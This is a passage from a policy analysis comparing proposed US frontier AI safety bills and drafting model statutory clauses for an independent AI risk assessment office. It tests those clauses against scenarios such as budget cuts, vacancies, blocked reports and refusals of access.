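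Two stronger proposals followed. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, introduced the MONITOR Act. Three members of the House, one of them a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The table follows the comparison of the three frontier bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

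| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Democrat | Democrat | Two Democrats, one Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
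| Can the government block a dangerous model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also let the centre limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and require meaningful human oversight of AI development.

Congress is unlikely to pass any of them soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed by then. A state may act first. A report commissioned by California's governor proposed emergency shutdown powers and independent monitors in AI companies, and the governor-elect has promised to work on its recommendations from January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

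Companies are also drafting laws. Anthropic has circulated a bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic says the bill contains sensible policies it has advocated since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

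In Britain, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has called for a statutory regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. This regulator would fill several of the gaps the committee identified, but it would not by itself give the institute a founding act.

### Six protections and how a clause could read

The draft clauses below are for an invented "AI Risk Office" in a parliamentary system like Britain's.

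#### Existence

An act protects a body only while its opponents lack the votes to repeal it, so Obernolte's bill would give the American centre more protection than a similar British act would give the AI Security Institute.

Creating the assessor in its own act is safer, as the threat to Britain's Climate Change Committee shows. FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI all combine the assessment system with rules for companies, so a later Congress that wanted to deregulate AI might abolish both together.

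> There shall be an AI Risk Office. It must assess serious risks from AI systems and report its findings to Parliament. It decides which systems to examine and how.

The word "shall" matters, because South Korea's act says only that a minister *may* run a safety institute.

#### Access

A legal right to information is useful but often not enough, as Canada's PBO has found. The OBR's role in the budget process gives the Treasury a reason to cooperate. The equivalent for AI is to make access to information a condition of something companies want, such as permission to release a model. MONITOR does this most directly.

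Tying access to release will work only if the assessor can keep up with submissions. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a testing requirement is only as binding as the American centre's capacity allows. If the centre could test two models a month and companies submitted four, the backlog would grow by two every month, and officials would soon face pressure to approve models without adequate testing.

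Legislators also have to choose between government testers and private ones. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verifiers. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results. Even under that rule, an evaluator that wants next year's contract has a reason to go easy this year. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testing could be faster and more independent. The experience of the budget offices supports that view, because the strongest of them do their own analysis.

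> A developer must give the Office 30 days' access to a covered model before releasing it or using it widely inside the company. The Office must be able to test the model with and without its safeguards. If the developer refuses, the Office must announce this within five days and notify the regulator, which may delay the release.

The clause covers internal use because a developer can apply a powerful model to its own research long before selling it. SAFE AI would also require testing before internal use.

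#### Publication

The best evidence for a legal duty to publish is the American centre, which could stop publishing without breaking any law. Such a duty for an AI risk assessment body needs exceptions, and the risk is that they will be too wide.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act required developers to publish a report on each new frontier model but permitted redactions to protect trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Each ground is reasonable in some cases, but together they could cover most of what a reader would need, since "risk-prevention mechanisms" could include the safeguards whose quality is in doubt. An assessor's own reports need narrower exceptions, and someone other than the company or the minister should apply them.

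> The Office must publish each assessment within 30 days of finishing it. It may withhold a passage only if publishing it would help someone cause serious harm, or would reveal a trade secret that has no bearing on the risk. The Office alone decides what to withhold. It must publish a log stating the length of each cut, the reason for it and who asked for it, and must show the full text to a committee of Parliament. It must always publish its overall conclusion.

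Suppose the Office writes a 40-page assessment and cuts six pages that describe how a model helped to plan an attack. Readers would still learn that the model gave serious help, that the Office withheld six pages to avoid assisting attackers, and that nobody outside the Office had asked for the cut. If the log of cuts showed that the developer had asked for 20 of 25, a committee would know what to ask about. Such a log would also help to settle disputes like Byrne's complaint that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence.

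Urgent dangers need a faster reporting route. Anthropic's draft would require evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and an independent office could adopt the same deadline.

#### Budget

Parliaments have silenced several bodies by cutting off their funding while leaving the acts that created them in force. The House bill on the American centre offers only weak protection against this. It would authorise $20 million a year for the fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but an authorisation permits Congress to provide money without requiring it to. The Administrative Conference waited years for money that Congress had authorised.

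Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. Brian Babin, the committee's chair, also wanted a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Such a cap could do as much harm as a small budget, as Cyprus's fiscal council found when it could not spend its full allocation.

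The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year and higher pay for experts, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). The FAQ puts the centre's current funding at $15 million, but Roll Call reports up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Either way, $100 million would be a large increase, and slightly more than the British institute gets.

Fixed sums are risky in a field where costs change so quickly. A levy on developers' AI spending would grow with the industry. If five companies each spent $10 billion a year, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $50 million, two and a half times the amount in the House bill. The levy would give the Office a small interest in the industry's growth, but no single company could cut off its funding.

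> Developers of covered models fund the Office through a levy set at a fixed share of their spending on AI development. The Office's budget must not fall below the previous year's, adjusted for inflation. No developer may choose or pay the people who test its models.

#### Appointment

The June draft would have let the Commerce Secretary appoint the centre's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). This would have put into law the arrangement that let the government fire a director within days of hiring him. Research on central banks suggests that governments use appointments to bypass other protections.

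The British and Canadian vacancies of 2025 and 2026 point to a better design, in which several people share the power to publish.

> A board of five runs the Office, and any three members may publish on its behalf. Members serve a single five-year term, with one term ending each year. The minister nominates members and a committee of Parliament confirms them. If the minister nominates nobody within 60 days of a vacancy, the committee makes the appointment. Only the committee may dismiss a member, and only for misconduct or incapacity.

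The clause doesn't bar people who have worked for AI companies, because so much of the expertise is there. It could reasonably bar members from holding shares in a developer or joining one within two years of leaving the body.

#### Duty to respond

The Spanish and Australian records suggest that a duty to reply produces replies more reliably than it changes policy. The EU's scientific panel on AI isn't backed by even such a duty. A duty to reply to an AI risk assessment body should cover companies as well as ministers, and should make empty answers easy to recognise.

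> Within 30 days of an assessment, the developer and the minister must each publish a reply to every recommendation addressed to them. The reply must say what they will do and by when, or why they reject the recommendation. Six months later the Office must report on whether they have done what they said they would.

The SAFE AI sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reports, transparency duties and civil penalties. All of these apply to companies, and they would not protect a government evaluator from a Commerce Secretary who wanted a softer finding.

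### Objections to a law

The British institute's record of voluntary access is the best argument against making access compulsory. A cooperating company may volunteer information that no official would think to request, whereas the OBR's legal right to information did not help it find spending pressures that the Treasury had not disclosed. Under a legal requirement, companies might send lawyers to meetings where they now send engineers. NetChoice, a technology industry group, has also warned that the audits and data-sharing in the Obernolte–Trahan legislation could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

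Some loss of goodwill is likely, but goodwill didn't protect the institute's access when the White House intervened in September 2026. Voluntary testing also puts the most cooperative companies at a disadvantage, since their rivals can skip it. Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that legislation is necessary to require independent monitors inside all AI companies. An AI law could set a minimum, as the 2011 act does for the OBR, and leave companies free to offer more. Criminal penalties for testers who leak trade secrets would partly address NetChoice's point.

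Another worry is that a law will become outdated. According to Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that favours a competitive market of private verifiers, says fixed rules won't work because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. The FRONTIER Act is already an example of how quickly this can happen. Its sponsors introduced it in July, and by November the revised version had a new category of catastrophic risk, from AI that improves itself.

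The July version of FRONTIER covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and larger developers had extra duties that depended on their revenue and AI spending. According to PolicyRisk, a Commerce official could raise the thresholds by rule, with a review at least every two years and a delay of at least 180 days before a change took effect. An update could therefore take about two and a half years, much longer than open-weight models have recently taken to catch up with the best closed ones at hacking. And if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, the thresholds would need to fall.

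SAFE AI has a similar timing problem, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

Budget law suggests a way round this. The OBR's broad task has outlasted repeated changes to the fiscal rules, while Spain's law now has a gap because it ties the duty to reply to named documents. An AI law should therefore name the harms in general terms and let the assessor choose the tests and thresholds. A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went further. It would have made testing in an Energy Department programme compulsory for the most powerful models, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. It would also have required a plan for permanent standards and licensing based on the results,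 according to the text on Congress.wiki. An assessor that chooses its own scope can also expand it, so Parliament could keep a right to reject each change by vote.

The last objection is to making one body both assessor and regulator. A regulator that has approved a model has a reason not to find fault with it later. Companies may also hide problems from testers who can fine them, and testers who expect to end up in court may write timid reports. The British committee's plan for a separate regulator avoids much of this, but SAFE AI does not, because the centre would both test models inside the companies and limit how the companies develop them.

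American transport safety offers a precedent for separating investigation from regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations, while other agencies regulate. Federal law also keeps the board's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for investigators to be frank.

Separation also has drawbacks. Few people can test advanced models, and two bodies would compete for them. An assessor without enforcement powers also depends on the regulator to act on a refusal, and the regulator might be slow or friendly to the industry. On balance, separation seems better if the regulator must consider the assessor's findings before it approves a model and must publish its reasons when it disagrees.

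### Five tests of the draft mandate

Suppose Parliament passes the six clauses, and the Office starts with a budget of £60 million. A later government comes to dislike it.

#### A hostile budget

The new chancellor offers £20 million. The budget clause makes this unlawful, so the government has to amend the act. Without a majority it would probably fail, as Australia's government did when it tried to abolish the Climate Change Authority. If it had one, it could put the amendment into a large budget bill, as Canada's government did with the National Round Table, and the protection would last a few months.

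In the United States the budget floor would offer hardly any protection, because Congress can pass a spending law that provides less than an earlier law promised. A reserve would help a little. If the Office had saved half a year's budget, £30 million, it could cover the £40 million annual gap for nine months, which might give supporters enough time to win the money back.

Adjusting the budget only for inflation would also leave the Office vulnerable if the cost of testing rose faster. If that cost rose by 30 percent a year and the budget by 3 percent, the Office could do only about half as much testing after three years. The levy should prevent this if developers' spending grows as quickly as the cost of testing.

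#### A vacant top post

If the chair resigns at the start of a five-year term and the minister nominates nobody, four members remain and the Office keeps publishing. Without the 60-day rule, membership would fall to three after a year and two after two years, and the Office would then lose its power to publish. With the rule, the parliamentary committee fills each vacancy.

The minister could instead nominate someone the industry likes. The committee can reject the nominee, but the governing party usually has a majority on British select committees, so loyal members might accept a weak candidate. The board has five members, so a government would need to fill three seats to control it, which would normally take three years.

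#### A blocked report

The Office might find that a model the government has bought for the benefits system is easy to manipulate, and the minister might ask it to withhold the assessment on security grounds. The publication clause would leave that decision to the Office. If the Office agreed to cut anything, the log would have to show that the minister had asked.

A finding that relies on secret intelligence would be hard to publish. The intelligence agencies could refuse to share information unless they controlled its publication, and Britain's official secrecy laws would apply to the Office's staff. The Office might have to withhold nearly all of that report, but it would still have to publish its overall conclusion and show the committee the full text. Outsiders would then know that the finding existed, which they can't know about the American centre's findings today.

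#### A company that refuses access

If an American developer declined to submit its next model, perhaps because the White House had asked it to wait, the Office would announce the refusal within five days and the regulator would delay the British launch. The company might then put Washington's request ahead of British sales for a while. If it did, British customers would complain to ministers, who might press the regulator to give way.

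The clause is weaker still against a company that publishes its model's weights, because people in Britain could download the model even if the regulator blocked its sale. The Office could download it too and test it without the company's consent, but only after release. Testing open models would also give the Office some idea of what the withheld model could do. The same clause would be much more effective in American law, because the company could not easily do without its home market.

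#### A government that ignores the finding

The Office recommends delaying a model that helps users attack power grids. The minister replies on the thirtieth day that existing measures are sufficient. This reply complies with the draft clause because it gives a reason for rejecting the recommendation. Six months later the Office reports that nothing has changed, and a committee questions the minister.

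The mandate does not force the government to do more. Parliament could bar the regulator from approving a model until the regulator has answered the Office's findings, which would give the assessment a fixed place in the decision, much as the OBR's forecast has in the budget. Ministers could still avoid this requirement by deciding whose assessment counts, as the US Senate majority did with the CBO's estimates in 2025, but they would have to do so in public and before the model's release. Whether that stopped them would depend on how many legislators and journalists read the Office's reports.
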